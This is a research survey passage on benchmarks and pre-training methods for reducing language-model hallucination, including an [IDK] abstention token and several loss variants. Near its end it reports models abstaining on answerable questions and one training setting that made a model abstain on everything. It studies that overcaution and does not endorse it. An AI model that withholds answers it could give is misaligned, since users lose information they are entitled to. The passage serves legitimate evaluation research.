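One more guess raises a model's expected F-score, $F$, if the guess's chance of being right is above $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 35% therefore gains from any guess that is more than 17.5% likely to be right. In Haas and colleagues' results, GPT-4o got 34.4% of questions right and 62.6% wrong, while Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% right and 16.3% wrong. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 34.9 to 28.3, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Subtracting one point per error instead gives −28.2 for GPT-4o and 2.9 for Claude.

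To keep the test hard, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered wrongly, which could put those models and their close relatives at a disadvantage. The difficulty also makes the test a poor choice for small experimental models. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both commercial products, got only about 10% right, so a research model with a billion parameters may score too low for an improvement to show.

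An error on SimpleQA Verified may mean that the fact was missing from the training text or that the model failed to recall it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test, FACTS Parametric, which only includes questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Most models train on Wikipedia, so errors on this test are more likely to be failures of recall.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. It targets imitative falsehoods, so it is not a good measure of errors about birthdays or other rare facts. In the original results, the best model was truthful on 58% of questions and people on 94%. The largest models were generally the least truthful. This is no longer true, even for base models, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators. Base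 models still score well below chat models of similar general ability.

The test has a free-answer version, which judge models grade, and several multiple-choice versions. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) explains that the multiple-choice version MC1 measures how often the model gives the true answer the highest probability. MC2 measures the total share of probability that the model gives to all the true answers. Both suit base models because they require no generated text.

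Many researchers instead show a chat model all the options at once, which makes the test easy to game. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of the options are "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana". They mean the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer, and a model can rule out both. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that tricks like this could answer about 79.6% of a 256-question sample correctly with the questions hidden. A working version reached 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

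The creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They doubt that models had been using the tricks, partly because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the longer list. This is weak evidence, since random guessing also scores higher with two options. The true answers in the new version can often be identified without seeing the questions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and whether they open with a negation, and it picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. On a cleaned set of 476 pairs, the classifier's accuracy falls to 52.2%, close to chance, and the ranking of models stays largely the same.

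When each answer is scored separately, base models can't use tricks that require comparing options, but these differences in style can still affect their scores. If new training text contains more flat denials, a model may give more probability to answers that begin with "No", which could raise its score without any gain in knowledge. The questions may also be in the training text. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA online. Across the 12 benchmarks they audited, such exposure tended to inflate accuracy.

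### Long answers and penalties for errors

Short questions don't test how a model writes a biography or a report, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on them carries over to long answers. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, splits long answers into small individual claims and measures factual precision, the share of those claims that are correct. Precision doesn't reflect what an answer leaves out. A biography with 16 correct claims out of 20 scores 80%, while one with five safe claims, all correct, scores 100%. A study that reports precision should also report the number of correct claims. Evaluators can test a base model this way by having it continue an opening line, but they then have to decide where its answer ends.

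AA-Omniscience is a current benchmark that penalises errors directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an AI agent to write 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics from authoritative sources. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A judge model then sorts the answers into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstentions ($a$), and two formulas summarise them:

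$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index uses the one-point penalty from the example above, so models A and B would score 20 and 40, and their hallucination rates would be 100% and 33%. The hallucination rate can mislead because its denominator leaves out right answers. If A learned the answers to 30 more questions and still guessed wrong on the other ten, it would make a quarter as many errors, but its rate would stay at 100%. In June 2026, a model with only a billion parameters had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking, 1%. A model can get such a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however little it knows.

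The index has a weakness too, because a model that always abstained would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original results. The best score then was 4.8. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is now 67, but the two versions' scores are not comparable because v1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. The benchmark also suits base models poorly, because they have not learned to follow an instruction to abstain.

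### Why lower loss and higher recall are not enough

Researchers who study pre-training often report the next-token loss, which takes little compute to measure and needs no benchmark. But the loss averages over every token in the test text, and most tokens are not facts. A model can lower the loss by getting better at predicting grammar or style.

A training change can lower the loss on factual tokens and still lead to more false statements. Suppose a text is about to give a councillor's year of birth. Before the change, the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the right year, 0.10 to one particular wrong year and 0.60 to a phrase saying that the year is unknown. Afterwards, these probabilities are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10. The loss on the right year falls from 3.00 to 1.61, but if the software always picks the most probable continuation, the output changes from the phrase saying that the year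 is unknown to the wrong year.

A model can also recall more facts while making more errors. For example, a model that goes from 30 right answers, 20 errors and 50 abstentions to 40 right answers, 45 errors and 15 abstentions has gained ten facts but more than doubled its errors. If a base model always answers, higher recall means fewer errors on the same test, but the model may still do worse on subjects it has never seen. Hron and colleagues found this when they trained models for more passes over the same facts. Tests of recall therefore need to be paired with questions about unfamiliar or invented subjects, where the right response is to abstain.

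### A checklist for judging a study

The most useful evidence comes from a matched comparison, in which two models have the same data, parameter count and compute and differ only in the change being tested. Few studies fully meet this standard, and readers can use the following questions to see where a study falls short.

- **Are data, parameters and computation equal?** If a team rewrites documents, its baseline should train on the originals for the same number of tokens. If it adds a memory to the network, the baseline needs an equal number of extra parameters. In continued pre-training, the fair comparison is with the same base model after equal training on ordinary text, not with the untouched base model.
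- **Did the added training text contain the test facts?** PopQA comes from Wikidata, so a team that adds Wikidata triples to its training text may be adding the answers. This is acceptable if the aim is to memorise those facts, but a claim of fewer hallucinations in general needs a test on other facts.
- **Do training and evaluation use different judges?** A model that trains on a judge's ratings can learn to write errors that the judge misses. The same judge will miss them again in the evaluation. A different judge helps, and so does a sample that people have checked by hand.
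- **Did the team train each model more than once?** Random starting values and the order of the data can change the result. Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on some models and found almost no variation, but that says nothing about variation between training runs. The choice of questions adds uncertainty as well: an accuracy of 30% on 1,000 questions has a margin of about three points either way.
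- **Were the test conditions identical?** Prompts, examples and the method of picking tokens should all match. As Hron and colleagues found, the method of picking tokens can change the hallucination rate by itself.
- **Did general ability survive?** A model may make fewer false statements because it has become less capable or says less. The study should report reasoning, language and knowledge tests that have no connection to the change.
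- **Does the gain last through post-training?** Lamba and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for testing single tasks without following hallucination from one stage to the next. A team that plans to release an assistant should run the same questions on the base model and again on the assistant.

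## Changing the training text and the weight of each token

Developers can add information to the training text, rearrange the documents, or weight some tokens more heavily in the loss, all without changing the model's architecture. The best-controlled evidence is on rearranging documents, which made models more faithful to supplied text but did not improve their recall of facts.

### How documents become training sequences

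A model trains on sequences of a fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens. To make them, software joins documents end to end, usually in random order and with a marker between them, and cuts the stream every 8,192 tokens. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) used a web corpus of 306 billion tokens in 235 million documents, or about 1,300 tokens per document. An average sequence therefore holds about six documents, so there is roughly one cut for every six documents. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, there would be about four cuts for every six documents.

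A cut can separate a sentence from the name of the person it describes. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) give the example of a sentence in Wikipedia's article on Barack Obama that refers to him only as "He" and gives 2005 to 2008 as his years in the US Senate for Illinois. If the cut falls between Obama's name and this sentence, the model still learns to predict the dates, but nothing in the sequence connects them with him. Lee and colleagues suggest that this leads models to confuse people who appear in similar contexts. One of their models named Gayle Forman as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*, instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. They did not trace this error to a cut, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

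Joining documents has a drawback too, since the model can attend past the marker to earlier documents, which are usually unrelated to the current one, unless developers block this.

### Topic prefixes and the sentence-completion loss

Lee and colleagues tested two remedies in continued pre-training on Wikipedia. The first, a topic prefix, adds the article's title before every sentence, so "Barack Obama" immediately precedes the sentence about Illinois wherever the text is cut.

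The second is a sentence-completion loss, which counts only the later part of each sentence. The opening "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false yet, but one of their models made it false by adding "a Lutheran minister". They therefore set the loss to zero for all tokens before a pivot. If a sentence has $n$ tokens and the pivot is token $k$, its loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=k}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

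The model still reads the earlier tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Lee and colleagues tried placing the pivot at the middle of the sentence, at a random point between 25% and 75% of its length, and at its grammatical root, usually the main verb. The middle worked about as well as the other two.

To test the models, they had them continue true and false opening sentences, then compared the results with a relevant Wikipedia article. The entity error is the share of named entities, such as people and places, that do not appear in the article. The support rate is the share of continuations that a separate model judges to follow from a sentence in the article. Ordinary sampling chose among the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability. A more cautious method narrowed this choice as each sentence went on. The results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, after true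 openings, were:

| Training | Entity error, ordinary sampling | Entity error, cautious sampling | Support rate, cautious sampling | Repetition, cautious sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 52.4% | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Wikipedia only | 52.5% | 42.7% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| Wikipedia with prefix | 34.4% | 27.6% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| Prefix and sentence-completion loss | 31.6% | 23.6% | 17.4% | 14.4% |

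In the Wikipedia-only control, more training on reliable text did not help by itself. Most of the drop in entity error came from the prefix. But the prefix alone gave a lower support rate than the base model, and only combining it with the new loss gave a higher one. The main results do not include the new loss without the prefix.

The best-known figure from this work is a fall in entity error from 33.3% to 14.5% in a model with 530 billion parameters, which combines the effects of the training changes and the switch to cautious sampling. With ordinary sampling, the error fell to 18.3%, still a large improvement. The variety of the output, measured by distinct four-word sequences, also fell from 0.90 to 0.68, and to 0.33 with cautious sampling. There was no Wikipedia-only control at this size.

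Some of the gain may come from continuations that contain less information. A continuation that keeps repeating the names in its opening has a low entity error, and repetition doubled in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The support rate also rose, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues also compared the entity error with human judgements of 200 continuations. The correlation was −0.77 with the judgements of one author, who checked each continuation closely, but only −0.46 with a majority vote that also included two crowd workers.

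This is early work on base models, and both the training text and the reference came from Wikipedia. It supports using the prefix to make a model use facts it has just trained on, but it doesn't establish that the prefix reduces errors on other facts or after post-training. Training sequences have also become longer since then, so documents are cut less often. Still, the prefix takes little extra compute, and a team could test it by comparing two runs on the same documents, with and without titles.

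### Placing related documents in one sequence

Shi and colleagues changed the order of the training documents but not their text. If a page about past World Cup prize money comes just before one about the 2022 prize, the model can use the first page to predict the second. A randomly chosen first page would be little help with that prediction.

Their software turned the opening 512 tokens of each document into a vector and searched for the ten documents with the most similar vectors. It also removed near-duplicates. It then linked the remaining documents to their neighbours in a network and looked for a path that visited every document once and kept similar ones together. The path started from a document with few links, moved repeatedly to the most similar unvisited neighbour, and jumped elsewhere when no unvisited neighbours were left. Finally, the software cut the path into sequences of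 8,192 tokens.

A path avoids the repetition caused by the more obvious method of placing each document beside its nearest neighbours. Some documents are neighbours of many others, so the model would see them repeatedly and see fewer different documents overall. Shi and colleagues trained models with the nearest-neighbour method as a second baseline.

They trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters from scratch, using the same data and number of steps for each method. This is close to a matched comparison. The extra cost was small: the search took 6 hours on 32 GPUs, compared with 9 days on 128 GPUs to train the largest model. Their main results included these scores:

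| Test | Random order | Neighbours, with repeats | Related documents on a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passages that conflict with memory) | 39.6 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| MemoTrap (instructions that conflict with memory) | 48.4 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 10.5 | 14.4 | 21.9 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved documents | 28.5 | 20.1 | 32.2 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 17.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
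| TriviaQA, with retrieved documents | 48.1 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 49.3 | 40.2 | 48.0 |

The path method did best on every test that supplied text. In NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, the right answer contradicts what the model is likely to have memorised, so these gains indicate that the model contradicts supplied text less often. Answers from memory did not improve, and on TriviaQA they were slightly worse. Shi and colleagues think their model probably memorises less.

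This can still reduce factual errors in a complete system. On TriviaQA, adding retrieved documents slightly lowered the baseline model's score but raised the path model's by 3.6 points. The method could help a developer who plans to use retrieval, but there is no reason to expect it to improve a model's unaided recall of rare facts.

Removing duplicates was essential to the path method's gain. In tests of models with 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 8.2 with random order and 7.3 with the path method. Without duplicate removal, the path method's perplexity rose to 8.3, probably because the model could copy from a near-identical document. The benefit may also shrink with later training. After fine-tuning on tasks with long texts, the path model led by an average of only 1.6 points, 34.1 to 32.5.

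### Teaching a model to name its sources

Unlike the previous two changes, source-aware training helps a reader check an answer. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and trained a model to produce the identifier after its answer. A reader can then look up the document to verify the answer, even though the model answers from memory.

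The experiment used a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 100,000 artificial documents, each with facts about up to four invented people. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". After continued pre-training on all the documents, the model learned to answer questions about half of them with citations. It was then tested on questions about the other half.

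When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of a document, the model learned to produce it after the whole document but not after a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this. Khalifa and colleagues also had to stop attention from crossing between documents, because the model otherwise linked an identifier with facts from neighbouring documents in the sequence.

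With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% without identifiers. When the answer was right, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time, so about 42% of all questions got both a correct answer and the correct source. However, repeating the identifiers made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. It also increased the number of training tokens by about 80%, so the improvement in answers is not a matched comparison. A variant that added fewer tokens placed the identifier once at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also worked, but made every answer longer.

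Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on real documents from Wikipedia, the web and scientific papers, as well as on newly written fictional ones. They used document titles as identifiers. Their baseline, passive indexing, simply adds the title to the end of each piece of text. Their own method, active indexing, adds generated questions and answers. Some of these name a document and ask about its contents, so the model learns to go from source to fact. Others draw on several documents and cite them in the answer, which trains the opposite direction. The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were:

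| Source of the questions | Answer score, passive | Answer score, active | Correct citations, passive | Correct citations, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 21.5 | 27.6 | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 14.5 | 17.6 | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 65.7 | 66.6 | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Fictional documents | 24.8 | 31.9 | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Active indexing added about seven times as many tokens as the original corpus contained. To check whether this volume explained the gain, Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the original fictional documents many more times. The model's score for naming a document when shown its full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its score for naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing reached 95.2% and 54.2% in the same experiment. Paraphrasing the facts without training the model to cite them also worked less well than active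 indexing, so the form of the extra text mattered as well as its quantity.

The Wikipedia result is less impressive than it looks, because a model can often guess that the answer comes from the page named after the main person or place. Even without any indexing, the model reached 20.0% on Wikipedia. In a separate test on fictional documents, about 40% of citations were correct even when the title gave little clue to the contents, which suggests that the model had learned which facts came from which sources.

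These citations still need checking. About two-thirds of those for scientific papers were wrong, although the scoring accepted only one source per question and may have marked some valid citations as wrong. The software let the model choose only from titles in the corpus, which prevents invented references, but a real document that doesn't support the answer may mislead readers just as much. The model's own citations were better than retrieval's when the search worked badly but worse when it worked well, so the method is more useful as a backup for retrieval than as a replacement.

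### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Adding information doesn't stop a model from learning falsehoods in its training text. A few bizarre examples can also have a large effect on training, because the loss, $-\ln p$, grows without limit as $p$, the probability the model assigns to the text, approaches zero. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) proposes ignoring the examples that the model predicts worst.

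They examined 300 headlines from the training data of a system that writes headlines for news articles, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, so a high loss was a useful warning sign. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained unsupported facts.

Loss truncation starts with ordinary training on all examples, because losses mean little before the model has learned the basics. The software then records the last 10,000 losses and sets a cut-off so that a chosen share $c$ of them lies above it. Any example whose loss is above the cut-off gets a loss of zero. In the headline-generation experiment, $c$ was 0.6, so about 60% of examples had no effect on the later part of training.

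Kang and Hashimoto back this up with a theorem. It limits the total variation distance (TV), which measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's text from the reference text:

$$\text{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat{p}) + 2c + c^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of examples that remain and $\hat{p}$ is the model. TV cannot exceed one, so the bound is useful only when $2c + c^2$ is below one, which requires $c$ to be below about 0.41. At the value of $c$ used for headlines, $2c + c^2$ is 1.56, so the theorem guarantees nothing and only the experiment supports dropping so much data.

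Crowd workers rated how well the article supported each headline. The new method scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best baseline and 3.63 for headlines written by people. But this score also depended on generating many headlines and choosing from the 10% with the lowest loss. Without this selection step, truncation raised a general quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered diversity from 0.98 to 0.88. The model was a small recurrent network, so the result is weak evidence about pre-training a Transformer.

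A more basic problem is that a high loss means something different in pre-training. A headline is written from an article, so a high-loss fact in the headline is probably unsupported. A web page usually has no such source, and a high-loss fact may just be rare. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that truncation favours easily predicted headlines. In pre-training, truncation could remove the only mention of a councillor's birthday and keep a popular misconception. In the earlier light bulb example, a well-trained model has a loss of 0.105 on "Edison" and 2.303 on "Swan", so dropping the highest tenth of losses at that position would remove every mention of Swan.

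This would add to the imbalance described in *PretrainRL* (2026), which argues that common facts already interfere with learning rare ones. Truncation might make a model mention fewer obscure details in free text, as it did with headlines. But when a user asks about such a detail directly, the model would have learned less about it and still would not have been trained to abstain.

### Choosing which tokens count

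Loss truncation ignores a whole example even if only one word is wrong, so it discards mostly correct text when errors are short. In a test on financial questions, *BALTO* (2026) found that hallucinated tokens made up an average of 2.77% of each answer. Token-selective losses act on individual tokens instead. The best known is RHO-1 (2024), which compares the model with a reference model trained on cleaner text. It trains only on the tokens where the model's loss most exceeds the reference model's.

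Take the sentence "She joined the council in Leeds in 1952" from a page about an obscure politician, and treat each word as a token. The losses in this table are invented for illustration:

| | She | joined | the | council | in | Leeds | in | 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's loss | 0.69 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 3.22 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 3.91 |
| Reference model's loss | 0.69 | 2.53 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 0.51 | 3.91 |
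| Ordinary loss | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sentence completion, from the middle | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Loss truncation, cut-off at 15 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| RHO-1, top half | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |

A topic prefix, a related document or an identifier leaves all eight words in the loss and changes what comes before or after them. The sentence-completion loss keeps the place and date but skips "council", which is also part of the fact. Truncation drops the sentence because its total loss is 16.35. RHO-1 selects words that are typical of biographies and skips "Leeds" and "1952", because the reference model hasn't learned these details about the politician either. RHO-1 could therefore neglect rare facts too, but because nothing marks them as learnable rather than because their loss is high. Training the reference model on the page would avoid this,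 but its developers would then already have a reliable source for the fact.

Other weighting schemes start from a list of what the model should learn. Repeating chosen examples, as Miao and Kearns did, gives them extra weight. If the model will look up certain values in a database, training can omit the loss on those values.

Recent comparisons of token selection provide little evidence about hallucination. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on mathematics and four general benchmarks. Counting every token in the loss gave 16.7% on mathematics and an average of 40.8% on the general benchmarks. RHO-1 gave 14.7% and 44.9%, and choosing tokens at random gave 11.3% and 45.3%. Random selection protected general ability about as well as RHO-1, so much of that benefit probably came from training on fewer tokens. RHO-1's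 advantage over random selection was on mathematics, the new task. None of these scores separates wrong answers from abstentions.

Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, tested a loss designed to reduce hallucination. They took summaries with deliberately inserted errors and labelled every token as good or bad. For example, if an altered summary had "October" where the correct month was November, "October" was labelled bad. They then trained the model to predict these labels instead of the next token, using a small classifier attached to one of the model's middle or later layers. Training adjusted a small set of added weights in the layers below. Afterwards they removed the classifier, kept the adjusted weights and generated text with the original output layer.

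On 11 sets of documents that differed from the training data, an automatic judge gave the Qwen3-8B version an average faithfulness score of 0.871, compared with 0.853 for ordinary fine-tuning. Labelling whole summaries as good or bad gave 0.843. Training on good tokens alone also worked less well, which fits the theoretical case for training models on falsehoods labelled as such. The method changes the loss, but the experiments cover only post-training, and the labels depend on a source document. Applying the method to facts in web text would require another way to identify false tokens.

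Qwen beat its original version even when the labels were random, so its improvement is weaker evidence that the labels themselves teach faithfulness. The evidence is stronger for the Llama and Gemma models, because random labels made their results substantially worse.

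## Training the model to predict “I don't know”

None of the changes described so far gives a model a way to abstain. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) adds an [IDK] token for this and trains the model to predict it where it would otherwise get the next token wrong. On PopQA, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 64.5% of questions to 5.7%, but its correct answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%.

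### What ordinary text teaches about ignorance

People mostly write about what they know. A local historian who doesn't know a councillor's birthday will usually leave it out, so a date nearly always follows "She was born on" in the training text. When "I don't know" appears, it reflects what the writer didn't know, which has little to do with what the model has learned. The next-token loss therefore does little to train the model to say "I don't know" when it hasn't learned the answer.

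Base models still hold usable information about their own uncertainty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) covers models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-training sometimes spoiled this calibration, as did reasoning step by step before answering.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a simple classifier to predict whether a base model's answer would be correct, using the vectors the model computes while reading the question. For Mistral 7B, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 55% to 78% across 16 datasets, where chance is 50%. These figures come from the best layer for each dataset, so they may be too high. A classifier trained on one dataset often did little better than chance on another, so these models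 don't seem to have a single internal signal for "I don't know".

### The [IDK] loss

Cohen and colleagues start from an existing base model and add [IDK] to its vocabulary with a random initial vector. They then do continued pre-training on ordinary text, without any labels for what is true or uncertain. Whenever the model's most probable token is not the one that came next, the loss moves part of the target to [IDK]. The share it moves is called the uncertainty factor:

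$$\lambda = \Pi \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{prob}(y_t = [\text{gold}] \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\max_i \text{prob}(y_t = i \mid y_{<t}, x)}\right)$$

Here [gold] is the token that actually came next, $y_{<t}$ and $x$ stand for the text so far, and the denominator is the highest probability that the model gives to any token. The constant $\Pi$ limits how much of the target can move, and Cohen and colleagues set it to ½. The loss for a wrong prediction is

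$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\left(\hat{\mathbf{y}},\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{y} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{[\text{IDK}]}\right)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the model's prediction, $\mathbf{y}$ is a target entirely on the right token and $\mathbf{1}_{[\text{IDK}]}$ is a target entirely on [IDK]. CE stands for cross-entropy, which extends the next-token loss to a divided target: it weights the negative log probability of each token by that token's share.

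When the prediction is right, $\lambda$ is zero. The loss then includes a term that penalises needless use of [IDK]:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FP-reg}} = -\log\left(1 - \text{prob}(y_t = [\text{IDK}] \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

The loss for a right prediction is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{FP-reg}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. The loss for a wrong prediction is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}}$ alone.

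Suppose the text so far is "Paris is the capital of", and the model wrongly favours "Germany". With invented probabilities, the targets are:

| Token | Model's probability | Ordinary target | Target with [IDK] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0.20 | 1 | 0.70 |
| [IDK] | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

The uncertainty factor is ½ × (1 − 0.20/0.50), or 0.30. The loss is −0.7 ln 0.20 − 0.3 ln 0.01, or 2.51, compared with 1.61 for the ordinary loss. The next adjustment makes both "France" and [IDK] more likely and "Germany" less likely. If "France" later reaches 0.60 and [IDK] is at 0.10, the prediction is right and the loss is −ln 0.60 − ln 0.90, or 0.62. From then on, training makes [IDK] less likely again.

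Because $\Pi$ is ½, at least half of the target always goes to the right token, so [IDK] should not displace a fact that the model can learn. [IDK] can still become the most likely prediction when the model cannot tell cases apart. Suppose a large group of obscure people have birthdays spread evenly over the year, and each date is one token. The right date differs from person to person, so the dates' part of the target is split among 365 tokens, while [IDK] receives its part almost every time. By the formula, the probabilities settle at nearly 0.50 for [IDK] and about 0.0014 for each date.

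The loss also moves probability to [IDK] when the model fails to predict a word that isn't a matter of fact. For example, many words could follow "She walked into the" without being false, but the model is penalized for not guessing the one the writer chose. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names.

### Precision and recall

The main experiment trained Mistral 7B on a billion tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text. The tests were TriviaQA, PopQA and three parts of LAMA, an older test of factual recall. GPT-4 first rewrote the TriviaQA and PopQA questions as sentences to complete. Precision here is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and recall is the share of all questions answered correctly.

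Cohen and colleagues compared [IDK] with three ways of making the original model abstain. A confidence threshold rejects an answer if its first token has too low a probability. P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and accepts one only if the largest group contains more than half of them. In this table, the error rates follow from the published precision and recall:

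| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA errors | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | PopQA errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Same text, ordinary loss | 52.2% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| Confidence threshold | 70.4% | 41.1% | 17.3% | 64.6% | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| P(True) | 58.8% | 47.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 29.0% | 43.0% |
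| Semantic entropy | 68.5% | 52.5% | 24.1% | 68.7% | 20.4% | 9.3% |
| [IDK] training | 72.5% | 52.0% | 19.7% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 5.7% |

Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed almost nothing, so the improvement comes from the new loss. PopQA gives the cleanest comparison between methods, because [IDK] training, the threshold and semantic entropy have nearly equal recall there. For about the same number of right answers, [IDK] training led to about half as many errors as the threshold and about three-fifths as many as semantic entropy. On the LAMA tests, its precision was only 0.5 to 1.8 points above that of semantic entropy, which needs no training. But semantic entropy requires generating several answers to every question, while the [IDK] model generates only one.

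The loss of recall was small on TriviaQA, but on PopQA the model lost more than two-fifths of its right answers, which doesn't fit Cohen and colleagues' description of the loss as small. It still scores higher than the base model if scoring deducts more than about a quarter of a point for each error. The threshold and semantic entropy lost just as many right answers, which suggests that the model's uncertainty about rare facts is a poor indicator of which ones it has learned.

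On a set of mostly multiple-choice tests, precision rose from 28.2% to 48.8% and recall fell to 20.8%. Summarisation scores barely changed (from 17.5 to 17.2 on legal texts, for example), but Cohen and colleagues had to switch [IDK] off here because it was likely to appear somewhere in any long output. This indicates that the model can still summarise, but does not show that [IDK] reduces errors in long answers.

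### Model size and damage to small models

Cohen and colleagues also trained Pythia models, a family built for research, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Recall rose steadily with size, while precision rose only slightly. A manual check of 200 wrong answers per model showed a similar trend. Before this training, the smallest model had correctly answered 18.5% of the checked questions, compared with 9% for Mistral. Another 16% of Mistral's wrong answers were abstentions in words, such as "unknown", compared with 7.5% of the smallest model's.

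The two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, became worse at ordinary prediction and only partly recovered. Their predictions drifted towards giving every token the same probability, and at the worst point the larger of the two got no predictions right. This happened because the new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made its negative logarithm, and hence the adjustments to the model, extremely large. Cohen and colleagues think a better starting value for the token might prevent this, but they did not test it.

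In larger models, training without the cap on $\lambda$ and the penalty for needless use of [IDK] could collapse into predicting [IDK] almost everywhere. With both safeguards, most runs were stable. Making $\lambda$ depend on the model's probabilities, instead of fixing it in advance, reduced wrong uses of [IDK] without greatly reducing correct ones.

### Does abstaining remove a hallucination or hide it?

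*PretrainRL* argues that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only conceals its hallucinations and can make it "lazy". The paper proposes making the truth more probable instead, and gives some evidence that models have knowledge to recover. On PopQA, the base model Qwen3-4B gave the right answer first for 13% of questions, but the right answer was among its 50 most probable candidates for 32%. If the model abstains when the right answer is among those candidates but not first, a half-learned fact goes unused. However, 50 guesses at a nationality or a colour will often include the right one by luck.

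A false statement does harm because someone may believe it, whereas a user who receives an abstention knows to look elsewhere. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no hidden knowledge of it to recover, and abstaining is how it avoids the lower bound on errors. Teaching a model more facts also leaves gaps, as the largest *PretrainRL* model still missed 37% of PopQA questions after training, though the published scores do not separate false answers from abstentions. A developer can combine the two approaches by first teaching a model more facts and then training it to abstain on the rest.

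A stronger objection is that models may become lazy and abstain when they could answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models that could choose "Unknown" did so on 34.5% of answerable questions. Rewarding abstention after pre-training can make the problem worse. In *KARL* (2026), one setting quickly led a model to abstain on everything. Abstention therefore reduces false statements, but it also withholds some correct answers.

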